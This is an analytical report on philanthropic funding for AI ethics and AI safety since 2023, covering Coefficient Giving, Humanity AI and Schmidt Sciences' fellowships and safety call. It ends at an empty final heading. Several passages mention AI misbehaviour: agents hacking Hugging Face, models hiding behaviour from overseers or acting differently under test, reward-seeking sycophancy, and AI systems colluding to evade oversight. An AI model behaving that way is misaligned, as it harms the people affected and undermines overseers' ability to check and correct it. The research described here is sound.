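# Funders that support both AI ethics and AI safety after 2023

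## The two camps, their money, and what funding both can mean

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research and advocacy about the harm that artificial intelligence can do. AI ethics deals with systems already in use: biased decisions, surveillance, effects on workers, and the lack of accountability when a system gets something wrong. AI safety deals with keeping advanced AI reliable and under human control, with an emphasis on preventing catastrophes, including human extinction. The two fields developed with different researchers and mostly different donors. Since 2023 a handful of grantmakers, among them Schmidt Sciences, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, have gained a reputation for cross-funding, where one grantmaker or pool of grantmakers pays for both kinds of work. That reputation may not be accurate, and a funder that does support both fields may still not bring them closer together.

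### Two fields and a quarrel

The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini did some of the best-known work in AI ethics, studying racial and gender bias in facial-recognition tools. These tools were on sale, and researchers could identify and count the people the tools misjudged. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023), the research persuaded Amazon, IBM and other companies to pull back on the technology in 2020.

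AI safety researchers more often work on failures that are rare, or that they expect from systems more capable than today's. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is known for its work on "AI control", which aims to stop a model from doing damage even if it is working against its operators. Some of these failures have become less hypothetical. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that when a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach.

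The boundary between the fields is blurry. People in both want outsiders to test AI systems and developers to answer for what they release. They differ mainly over which harms to prioritise, and so over where additional money should go. Foundations on the ethics side tend to use a broader label, public-interest AI, which covers democracy, education and culture as well as bias and labour. Most AI ethics work fits under this label.

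By 2023 the camps were arguing in public about attention and money. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, had published a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the Center for AI Safety had warned of a "risk of extinction". Many ethics researchers thought such warnings drew lawmakers' and donors' attention away from people AI was already harming, while many safety researchers thought hardly anyone was working on the larger danger. The sources of each camp's money added to the suspicion. Gebru had launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 with grants from established foundations, to work "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". The Center for AI Safety got most of its support from a foundation funded by a Facebook fortune.

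### Where the money comes from

That foundation was Open Philanthropy, which announced on 18 November 2025 that it had changed its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It manages the giving of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has funded AI safety since 2015. AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports, alongside global health and farm animal welfare. Smith puts its giving to date at $7 billion, most of it from the couple. The organisation now recruits other donors, and its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) that it directed more than $200 million from them in 2025. Total giving that year was over $1 billion, so roughly four-fifths still came from the couple.

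The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the safety side's other long-standing major funder. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has financed it since 2019, and most of its grants go to reducing existential risk from AI. In 2026 it took on a second funder, Moskovitz, for the first time. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey by a platform that itself makes safety grants, reports that Tallinn covered $34.1 million of that year's main round and Moskovitz $29.0 million. The safety side's two best-known funders therefore now share a donor. A mid-2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* also observed that the big safety funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders.

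Ethics groups combine grants from several foundations. DAIR raised its first $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and Open Society Foundations. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and Mozilla. AI is one concern among many for most of these funders, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's account of 2023 includes no single ethics donor comparable to Moskovitz and Tuna on the safety side.

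The contrast between technology fortunes and old foundations is only a rough guide. Pierre Omidyar made his money at eBay, but his network was already funding data privacy and advocacy for regulation in 2023. The Chronicle of Philanthropy divided funders into enthusiasts and sceptics about AI rather than by camp, which put Ford and Open Philanthropy on the same side and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on the other.

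### How large the two streams are

Manifund's figures, the most current for the safety side, are estimates based on public grant lists, job advertisements and some private communication. The closest figure to a total for the ethics side comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that support public-interest AI. It has committed $500 million over five years, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

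| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion expected | For 2025, public grants from two of its funds, added up by Manifund |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Grants recommended, mostly on AI risk |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million, a guess | AI safety research only |
| Humanity AI | Launched in October | About $100 million a year | The pledge, spread evenly over five years |

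The 2025 entries in Manifund's survey total about $566 million, and Coefficient accounts for 72 percent of that. Schmidt Sciences, the most prominent safety funder among those that supposedly support both camps, accounts for less than 2 percent.

The available figures don't really support a ratio between the two streams of funding, first because they don't define "AI safety" consistently. Coefficient's giving for 2025 has three different totals, each reasonable for what it counts. Berger's letter lists $157 million for technical AI safety research, up from $46 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building. Manifund reaches $409 million by adding Coefficient's main AI fund to a second fund for global catastrophic risks, a category that can cover more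 than AI.

Funding for AI ethics is defined just as loosely. Humanity AI lists "security" among its five issue areas, but its founders' examples were driverless cars and automated credit decisions, which are closer to ethics than to catastrophic risk. The five areas also include education and culture, so an unknown part of the $500 million will go to work that few researchers would call AI ethics.

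Some safety money also appears in the tables twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants, and both have a row in Manifund's survey. Manifund acknowledges the double counting and judges that it does not change the overall picture, which seems right because the regranting funds are small. Omissions may matter more, since Coefficient's public grants database does not include its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million to a new alignment organisation named Resolution. Forecasts can also change considerably. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026 but ended up recommending far more.

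The hardest difference to correct for is between money promised and money paid. The $500 million is a pledge. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, from May 2026, covers the first grants from the coalition's joint account. Only $8 million of that sum had named recipients, and the other $10 million was for an open call that took applications until 21 October (Humanity AI, 2026). Coefficient's totals are also commitments, and recent ones include more than $70 million to Redwood over two years and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the technology. Payments can fall far short of commitments. Manifund cites a press report from September 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million.

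Even on the narrowest of the three definitions, Coefficient alone gave more to AI safety in 2025 than Humanity AI's yearly average, and it expects to give about ten times that average in 2026. This does not show that AI safety gets more money than AI ethics overall. Rockefeller and Open Society, both early backers of DAIR, are not among Humanity AI's ten founders, and the founders may well fund AI ethics outside the coalition. The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in 2023 that hundreds of millions of dollars had already been committed to "ethical A.I.", but it used the phrase loosely, including AI for climate prediction and drug discovery.

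### Aligned grants and pooled funds

Foundations can act together in two main ways. In aligned grantmaking, they agree on priorities, but each foundation chooses its own grantees and funds them from its own budget, under its own board. In a pooled fund, they put money into a single account, and one staff or committee makes grants from it.

Humanity AI uses both aligned and pooled funding. The Marietta Times (2025) reported that the partners would coordinate their separate grants first and pool new money the following year in a fund managed by Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. The $10 million announced in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* is aligned money, because MacArthur picked the grants and counted them towards the common effort.

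Aligned grantmaking is easy to start because no board gives up control, but it is hard to audit. MacArthur describes the $500 million as "new investments", but the founders announced one total with no breakdown by foundation. A grant from a foundation's own budget also looks much the same whether the coalition prompted it or the foundation would have made it anyway. Aligned grantmaking may also produce no cross-funding, because a foundation that cares about workers' rights and one that cares about loss of control can both sign a statement of shared priorities and keep funding the same work as before.

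Members of a pooled fund have to agree on more, since they must accept a single list of grantees. The fund's terms can still limit it to one camp's work, even when its backers are varied. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names its backers as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the McGovern and Packard foundations. The fund's purpose was safety research on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time.

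### Three levels of cross-funding

"Funds both" can describe very different arrangements, and it helps to rank them by how much contact they require between the camps.

1. One funder runs separate programmes, and each programme supports one camp.
2. The camps have a shared grantee: one organisation takes money both from funders rooted in AI safety and from public-interest foundations.
3. People from both camps carry out a joint project, sharing a method, an organisation or the authorship of the results.

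Suppose an invented funder, the Alder Foundation, makes three grants of $500,000 each. Its civil rights programme gives one to a legal clinic for people who lost welfare benefits through an automated decision. Its science programme gives another to a laboratory that tests whether AI models hide what they are doing from their overseers. With those two grants, Alder has reached the first level and can truthfully describe itself in its annual report as a supporter of both AI ethics and AI safety. It has parallel portfolios, with grants chosen separately and given to people who do not work together and may not know of each other.

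If the laboratory gets the rest of its budget from a safety donor like Tallinn, it becomes a shared grantee, because Alder is a public-interest foundation. Alder's $500,000 then counts at the second level as well. This is some evidence of common ground, because two kinds of funder approved the same organisation. The evidence is weaker if the laboratory spends Alder's money on one team and Tallinn's on another.

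The third grant pays the clinic's lawyers and the laboratory's engineers to design one audit for benefits software. The audit has to catch unfair refusals and detect a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Each side has to learn some of what the other knows to finish the work, and both sign the result. This level is integration, the only one of the three at which the grant itself requires the camps to cooperate.

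Each level also needs different evidence. A funder's own grant list is enough to establish the first. The Packard Foundation, for example, paid into the AI Safety Fund and is a founding member of Humanity AI. The second requires the grant lists of at least two funders, and those lists have gaps, such as Coefficient's missing $160 million. Grant lists are little use for the third, which requires looking at who did the work and whose names are on it.

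## Three views of what shared funding does

Hardly anyone has written about shared funding directly, but money comes up often in the long argument about why the two camps are apart and whether anyone should try to join them. That argument includes three views of shared funding. The first is that it brings the camps together. The second is that it pays for both and leaves them as separate as before. The third, which has supporters in each camp, is that bringing them together is the wrong goal, whoever pays. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and several supply evidence for more than one.

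### Shared funders bring the camps together

One view is that a funder that supports both camps should give them less to fight about, if they are fighting partly about money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe the divide as a continuing struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention. A legal clinic with its own grant, for example, has less reason to resent a laboratory's grant.

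Sharing a funder can also create rivalry. A clinic that could never have got money from Tallinn loses little when he funds a safety laboratory, but if both apply to one foundation with a fixed AI budget, each grant to the laboratory leaves less for the clinic. The funder reduces rivalry only if it adds money or promises each camp a share, and promising fixed shares is close to running parallel portfolios.

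Shared grantees look more promising, because an organisation that needs both kinds of funder has to justify its work to both and will probably hire people who can. The Packard Foundation's grant record for the *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* shows how a public-interest foundation can come to pay for safety work. Packard gave the institute $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from around the world to work on reducing risks from AI. The 2025 grant came from a budget for special initiatives. The 2026 grant came from the funding area for democracy and rights, which also supports work much closer to AI ethics. However, Packard describes the purpose as getting scientists from different parts of the world to work together, and doesn't mention ethics researchers.

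Shared funding might also affect the ethics and safety camps through meetings. Eighteen funders make grants and plan strategy together through a pooled fund, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation said that taking part had helped Hewlett understand global trends in AI and fit Europe into its grantmaking. This benefits foundation staff, but to affect the camps, those staff would have to change which grants they make or bring the grantees together.

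The most prominent appeal for a broader set of funders is Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), which argues that new donors could help build "a more effective coalition behind AI safety and security". Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, passes up some promising grants, such as those to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. Many grantees also don't want a single donor to supply most of their budget, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give roughly one more. New donors might also notice what Coefficient has missed. Coefficient admits that it was slow to act on the rising value of technical safety research, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been supporting some. For these reasons, it estimates that the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good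 Ventures' marginal grants in the field.

This is a much weaker claim than that shared funding reconciles the camps. Coefficient wants a politically and geographically varied coalition behind AI safety, with right-of-centre donors funding right-of-centre groups and European donors funding groups that work on European policy. It also prefers advising donors on their separate giving to creating central pooled funds, because policy groups benefit from backers who suit their local politics. If that is right, having one funder for everybody could be a handicap, since a safety group trying to persuade conservative lawmakers may not want a grant from a progressive foundation.

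Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, come closer to supporting the hopeful view. They say that separate funding streams, conferences and university departments help sustain the divide. Their remedies include joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together and have mixed panels review their work. They don't propose a shared funder, but a foundation could easily adopt both rules for its own grants.

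Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask, without answering, how far particular sources of money encourage researchers to attack the other camp instead of working with it. They suggest "funding-neutral spaces" for joint work, which is almost the opposite of relying on a shared funder. Their own study slightly supports the hopeful view, since Schmidt Sciences, which also funds safety research, funded part of Kasirzadeh's work.

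The hopeful view does not explain how funding both fields would bring their researchers into contact. Its defenders can fairly answer that a funder could make contact a condition of the grant, and that if grants without this condition failed, that would be little evidence about grants with it.

### Shared funding leaves parallel portfolios

Brad Leclerc's *Closing the Gap* (2026) makes the fullest argument that money keeps the camps apart. Leclerc starts from Roytburg and Miller's finding that 83 percent of collaborations in their sample stayed inside one camp. He accepts that some of this comes from honest intellectual differences, but attributes much of the rest to funding.

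He first argues that the two sides' funders use reviewers with different backgrounds and theories of how change happens, and therefore different ideas of good work. Coefficient's reviewers understand the value of a finding about what goes on inside a model, while MacArthur's understand the value of a fairness audit. A researcher who wants to do both kinds of work has to satisfy both groups, and most researchers pick one.

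Leclerc then argues that criticism of the other camp helps win grants. When ethics researchers argue that talk of human extinction diverts money from people whom AI already harms, they are sincere, but they are also giving a progressive foundation a reason to fund their work. When safety researchers dismiss ethics work as technically weak, they present themselves as rigorous, which safety funders reward. Leclerc doesn't accuse anyone of inventing these arguments for money, because funders can sustain the criticism by continuing to choose the people who make it.

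Leclerc's example is a 2024 paper on "safetywashing" by Ren and colleagues, which found that some safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. Both camps should want better tests. But according to Leclerc, ethics researchers cited the paper as proof that safety research is for show, safety researchers cited it as a reason for more rigorous safety research, and no joint programme followed. He doesn't name anyone who cited it in either way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study partly supports him. They found papers from both fields making the same complaint about what evaluations can establish, and they thought a joint account of the problem was the largest opportunity for cooperation.

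The best part of the essay is a worked example that applies interpretability, a set of AI safety methods for examining a model's internal workings, to a question from AI ethics. A researcher wants to find out how a language model encodes racial bias. The researcher might give the model pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and record the model's internal activity on each. A consistent difference within the pairs might reveal a pattern that tracks race. The researcher could then suppress the pattern and see whether the model's decisions change.

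The researcher then has to find funding for the study. Coefficient's 2025 call for proposals listed 21 research directions, and in Leclerc's reading, their language doesn't fit a project about racial bias and distributive justice. Humanity AI's five areas don't mention interpretability, and he expects its reviewers to ask about community outcomes when the application is about activation vectors, the numerical patterns inside the model. Neither funder objects to the study, but it doesn't fit the application categories of either. The researcher ends up disguising the work, either by slipping the fairness question into a safety grant or by playing down the method in an ethics grant.

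Leclerc is probably too pessimistic about Humanity AI. According to the MacArthur Foundation, the coalition's security area explicitly covers automated decisions about credit and lending, so a study of a lending model could reasonably qualify. Leclerc also wrote before the coalition made its first joint grants. His example still raises a problem with review, because a funder can consider a topic eligible without having a reviewer who can judge the method.

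He also exaggerates when he writes that a researcher who tries to do both "basically doesn't exist". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite AI ethics work that uses autoencoders (networks that learn compressed representations of data) to understand bias. Safety researchers use related tools to find concepts inside models. Someone funded the ethics work, though perhaps by the indirect route that Leclerc describes.

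He wrongly calls Humanity AI's $500 million about four times Coefficient's annual spending on AI safety. That compares a five-year pledge with a single year's spending, and it relies on an outdated projection of a little over $130 million for 2025. On a yearly basis, the pledge is between a quarter and two-thirds of what Coefficient gave in 2025, depending on which of its totals one uses. The error undercuts the impression that ethics now has the richer funder, but it doesn't damage his main argument, which depends on how funders choose grants and would apply at any scale.

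A more serious gap is that Leclerc doesn't show that attacking the other camp helps researchers win grants. He would need to compare the grants won by researchers who do this with those won by similar researchers who don't. The disagreement could also come before the funding, if people who already disagree about AI seek out donors who share their views.

Leclerc is writing about separate donors, but his reasoning can be extended to a single funder that supports both fields. A foundation with an ethics programme and a safety programme can have different application forms, reviewers and ideas of success for each. The study of racial bias would then fit neither programme, just as it fits neither Coefficient nor Humanity AI. That prediction seems right to me for a funder that changes only the number of causes it supports. But a single foundation can rewrite its own forms more easily than two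 foundations can agree on one, and Leclerc thinks that joint research needs funding that rewards it. He is arguing against the usual way of giving grants, which leaves room for a shared funder that works differently.

Parallel portfolios may also have advantages. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for an arrangement in which the two fields share venues or divide the work, with one handling fairness and the other alignment, but don't discuss how their work fits together. They point out that this can hold a broad coalition together and present a united front to regulators. The drawbacks are that problems on the boundary get missed, each field reinvents the other's ideas, and either can mention the other's concerns as cover without changing what it does. These drawbacks may be acceptable to a funder that simply wants more good work in both fields.

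Leclerc favors independent technical infrastructure that would let ethics researchers examine models without relying on safety researchers' benchmarks or on access from AI companies. He acknowledges that some ethics researchers wouldn't want it, because they suspect that a push for technical tools is another way of telling them their work counts only when it looks like safety research.

### Integration is the wrong goal

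That suspicion is part of a broader case against integration from the ethics side. The best-known objection, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that focusing on unlikely but enormous future risks takes talent, funding and attention away from harms already happening, mostly to marginalised people.

Gebru, Bender and two co-authors made the argument in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), their response to that year's pause letter. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including systems for marking synthetic media. But they objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these, and that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and to hold them accountable for what their products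 do. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and migrants under automated border surveillance, to have a say.

Gebru has tied this criticism to money. At a 2023 event, recorded in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she discussed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has shaped much of AI safety. She said that AI researchers could avoid its adherents a decade earlier, but that by 2023 they were among the field's leading funders and had put hundreds of millions of dollars into Anthropic. She argued that their outlook suits billionaires because it asks them to save humanity from a future catastrophe and lets them ignore the people their companies exploit. By this argument, an ethics group that takes a donor's money risks accepting the donor's view of whose problems matter.

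That view leads to a fear of being absorbed. In a paper summarised on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the movement to build human-level AI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability. If they are right, ethics researchers who joined a project on safety would make that evasion more credible. Gebru has since added an engineering objection, saying in an interview for the AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI* (2026) that general-purpose models are "never going to be safe" because nobody can define the task they are meant to perform. She does favour pooling resources, but among groups that already share a purpose. She would have small organisations build tools for specific purposes and share their data and computing power. DAIR estimates that a computing cluster with a one-time cost of $400,000 would replace almost $2 million a year in cloud services.

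Her co-author Emily Bender denies there is even a rift to repair. In a July 2023 piece that OODA Loop reposted, she called it ahistorical to describe the two camps as a "schism". If they were never one community, a funder that tries to reunite them is starting from a mistaken premise.

When applied to money, the distraction argument holds only if safety funding comes at the expense of ethics funding. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) report in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* that the camps disagree about how zero-sum resources are, and that some on the safety side deny there is an imbalance. Most of the large safety donors chose the cause because they feared catastrophe, and it isn't obvious that they would otherwise have funded work on workplace surveillance. The argument is stronger when applied to attention, because a legislature has limited time for AI and work on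 one bill leaves less time for others.

It is also harder to call the risks in the pause letter "hypothetical", as the 2023 statement did, now that a swarm of AI agents has broken into Hugging Face. Disliking an idea's origins doesn't show that the idea is false. Bristow and colleagues cite researchers inside and outside AI safety who argue that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether Gebru and Torres's label for the movement is informative.

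AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes much of the ethics side's complaint but accepts that long-term risks are serious. It objects to the outsized attention that superintelligence gets while existing models already need governing. An organisation with that position could work with safety researchers on present systems while still arguing with them about priorities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh similarly recommend that the two fields work together on shared problems, but they doubt that merging the communities or their worldviews would be feasible or even desirable. They also concede that cooperation might sometimes dilute good governance, which is close to what Gebru fears.

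The safety side has its own case for staying separate. The main part, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that ethics proposals are hard to turn into engineering. A call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be right without specifying what a developer should change in a model's design or training. Leclerc cites Munn's 2023 paper *The uselessness of AI ethics* for the same point. A safety funder that accepts this argument has little reason to pay for joint work, because it would expect its engineers to spend their time in discussions that produce nothing they can build.

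Some evidence suggests that joint work avoids engineering. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify thousands of AI ethics and AI safety papers, and checked the rarer categories by hand. They found 59 that engaged closely with the other field and connected the two fields' concerns. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against adversarial attack, compared with about a fifth of the papers that ignored the other field. But the 59 included work from both camps, so the pattern can't be a failing of ethics researchers alone. It may only mean that the two fields meet most naturally on questions about values.

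The scoping argument also depends on the assumption that the remedy has to be a change to the model. The ethics side often wants a change in the law or in how an institution uses the model. A new right of appeal for someone refused a loan, for example, can be specific without changing the code. Ethics researchers have also developed practical methods, including tests for bias and standard documents that record what went into a dataset or how a model performs. The facial-recognition research described earlier led companies to pull back their products, which is a more concrete result than many technical papers have produced.

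A separate argument for specialised funding starts from the size of the danger. Bristow and colleagues describe a worry on the safety side that working only on present harms could be like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Coefficient claims, more moderately, that safety is underfunded for the scale of the risks it addresses, and estimates that philanthropy for climate change was about 20 times larger. It also believes that grantmaking improves with experience, and offers new donors the benefit of its own nearly ten years of grantmaking. A funder with those beliefs has good reason to hire specialists and judge each grant by how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. A second goal would make those choices harder and might weaken the grants in both fields.

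Specialists can miss things, however. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, safety researchers escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths. The loss may be greatest on social questions. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety's focus on technology led it to sideline AI's complex effects on society. Coefficient is trying to address blind spots by recruiting more independent donors, which should help with errors that another safety donor would catch but is less likely to help with assumptions they all share.

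### Questions of fact

Much of this disagreement is about values, so grant records can't settle it. Someone who thinks joint work would corrupt AI ethics won't be reassured to learn that it is common. But the views also rest on different assumptions about what has happened, which can be checked.

The test of whether a funder supports both AI ethics and AI safety has to be what its individual grants paid for. A foundation that lists "safety" but means the safety of driverless cars isn't a case of cross-funding, so its record isn't evidence of whether cross-funding works.

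If shared funders draw the camps together, more organisations should receive money from both sides, and that money should support the same staff and projects. If Leclerc is right, there should be few such organisations, and they will probably describe themselves differently to each donor.

A useful test would compare how often researchers from the two camps collaborate when they share a funder with how often similar researchers collaborate when they don't. A general rise in joint papers could have other causes, such as both camps now studying the same language models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that private funding and other political and economic pressures may be the main drivers of confrontation, but they didn't measure these pressures in their study.

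Leclerc's essay contains an explanation other than shared funding for any fall in hostility between the two camps. Both want outside oversight of AI, and both face Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns for lighter regulation and aims to raise $125 million. People with a common opponent may stop attacking each other even if they don't share a donor. Crediting the funders would require evidence that relations improved after the grants arrived, and improved most among the recipients.

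## Schmidt Sciences and the joint safety research funds

Schmidt Sciences is a nonprofit that Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, founded in 2024 to fund scientific research in fields such as AI, astrophysics and climate. Its AI2050 programme gives fellowships to researchers whose work might help AI benefit society, and a separate programme funds technical research on AI safety. Schmidt Sciences has also joined other donors in two funds that support safety research, the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. Its reputation for supporting both AI ethics and AI safety therefore depends mostly on what the AI2050 fellows do with their money.

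### The AI2050 fellowships

The Schmidts committed $125 million over five years to AI2050, which started in 2022, according to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025), a notice from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. The programme asks researchers to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has been hugely beneficial, and to work on the problems that people must have solved to get there.

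Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised up to $12 million over two years to a cohort of 25 fellows. Schmidt Sciences (2025) promised more than $18 million over three years to the next cohort, of 28. Both commitments come to about $6 million a year. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reported another 28 fellows in October 2026, which brings the total since 2022 to 127.

AI2050 takes fellowship candidates only through closed nominations, so researchers can't apply. This removes one of the obstacles that Leclerc described, since researchers whose work falls between the camps don't have to fit it to an application form. But outsiders can't see what the nominators were looking for. Eric Schmidt co-chairs the programme with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, so an ethics group like DAIR, which wants to be free of large technology companies' influence, might not want a fellowship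 from them.

People from both camps have become fellows. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists Dan Hendrycks and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in the 2023 early-career cohort. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which issued that year's warning about extinction, and Kasirzadeh co-wrote the study of the divide discussed earlier. The fellows' projects are better evidence of what Schmidt supports than their names, because an ethics researcher could use a fellowship for something unrelated to ethics.

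### Sorting the fellows by project

Schmidt's yearly announcements describe the senior fellows' projects but only name the early-career fellows. The table below therefore covers all 12 senior fellows from 2024 and 2025, using the announcements' short descriptions.

A project's classification depends on its stated aim, not on the researcher's reputation. A project counts as ethics if its aim concerns the effects of AI systems on people's rights, treatment or work, and as safety if the aim is to make AI systems more reliable, predictable or controllable. It counts as both if it has both aims, and as neither if it aims to make AI more capable or to use it for research in another field.

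| Senior fellow | Year | Stated project | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Autor | 2024 | How AI will shape employment and income | Ethics |
| Yejin Choi | 2024 | Methods for AI to reflect many human value systems | Both |
| Carla Gomes | 2024 | Combining types of AI reasoning for scientific discovery and decisions | Neither |
| Roger Grosse | 2024 | Bounding the probability of rare, problematic behaviour | Safety |
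| Michael Wooldridge | 2024 | Language-model agents that plan and cooperate | Neither |
| Alán Aspuru-Guzik | 2025 | An AI chemist that works with human chemists | Neither |
| Surya Ganguli | 2025 | Theories of how large models learn and reason | Safety |
| Shirley Ho | 2025 | Joining specialised scientific models to general ones | Neither |
| Sheila McIlraith | 2025 | AI that understands others' beliefs and considers human welfare | Safety |
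| Dawn Song | 2025 | AI that writes code and proves it correct and secure | Safety |
| Philip Torr | 2025 | AI that can reason about history | Neither |
| Luke Zettlemoyer | 2025 | Alternatives to one central model trained on all data | Neither |

Half of the projects are about neither AI safety nor AI ethics. Of the other half, four are about safety, one is about ethics and one is about both. The 2025 group has three safety projects and no ethics projects.

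Several of these classifications are debatable. Ganguli's project is basic science, and it counts as safety only because the announcement presents it as a foundation for "explainable and trustworthy intelligence". Song's could be classed as ordinary software security. Moving both to "neither" would leave two safety projects. Autor studies the labour market, which falls within this definition of AI ethics, but an economist might not use that term. Choi's project is the only candidate for "both", because it is technical work on how a model behaves and also addresses the ethical question of whose values the model follows. However these projects are classified, AI2050 mainly funds general AI research, with some safety and less ethics.

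The early-career fellows include clearer examples. On the safety side, *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* describes a project in which Gleave's team first builds models with sophisticated hidden behaviours and then develops tools to find and remove them. The team knows what it hid, so it can check whether the tools work. If they do, developers could use them to look for hidden objectives that nobody put there on purpose.

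Schmidt Sciences has funded fellows who work on AI ethics. Its profile *Juan Carlos Perdomo* describes a 2026 fellow's work on how public institutions use AI to ration scarce services, such as deciding which patients see a doctor or which unemployed workers get job training. Perdomo will develop the theory needed to make such systems efficient and fair, then apply it with government agencies. Another profile, *Bryan Wilder*, covers a 2022 fellow who set out to track health disparities and reduce bias in the models that healthcare providers use to predict risk. His resulting papers include two on auditing systems for fairness.

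Other awards fit neither camp. The Kempner Institute's *Schmidt Sciences Awards Early Career Fellowships to Michael Albergo, Melanie Weber* (2025) says that Weber will use geometry to build more efficient AI tools for science. The University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to address data scarcity in drug discovery* reports a 2026 award. Moore and Halpern's *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (2026) notes that the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, a 2026 senior fellow, sits on the board of the MacArthur Foundation. His board seat connects Schmidt to the public-interest foundations, but his project is about turning patterns that AI detects into theories that scientists can test.

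### The safety programme and its 2026 call

Schmidt Sciences announced its AI Safety Science programme in February 2025. Schmidt Sciences (2025) reported that by July it had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, an average of roughly $370,000 each. The programme is now called Science of Trustworthy AI, and its 2026 call for proposals offered much larger grants, each lasting one to three years, in two tiers: up to $1 million, and $1 million to $5 million or more.

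The research agenda for the call, Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), has three aims. The first is to describe misalignment, where a system's behaviour departs from what people intended, and to forecast when it will happen. The agenda identifies two possible causes. Developers may give the model an objective that doesn't capture what they want. Or the objective may be compatible with several kinds of behaviour that look the same in training, and the model may learn the wrong one. For example, a model that learns from users' ratings might learn to win approval when its developers wanted it to be helpful. Approval and helpfulness usually coincide, but not when a user is mistaken and would prefer not to hear it. Schmidt Sciences wants researchers to find signs of such problems before a model is deployed.

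The second aim is to develop measurements and interventions that still work outside the conditions under which they were tested. A good safety test should measure the property it is meant to measure, predict how a model will behave in real use, and remain informative when the model can detect the test. An intervention should change what a model has learned, because a model can learn to give better answers in familiar situations and still behave badly in new ones.

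The third aim is to oversee systems that are more capable than the people checking them. Possible methods include breaking a task into parts that a person can verify and having two models debate so that a weaker judge can spot the errors. This aim also covers groups of interacting AI systems, which might collude to get around oversight or cause harm together even when each one behaves well on its own.

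Individuals, research teams, universities, national laboratories and nonprofit research organisations in any country could apply by 17 May 2026, with overheads capped at 10 percent. Schmidt Sciences also offered computing resources and help from software engineers. It preferred joint proposals from several laboratories, and considered grouping projects under the third aim to speed up progress. That preference could bring together different kinds of researcher, but the terms do not require any of them to come from AI ethics. The call also appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that many safety researchers read.

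### Whether fairness research fits the call

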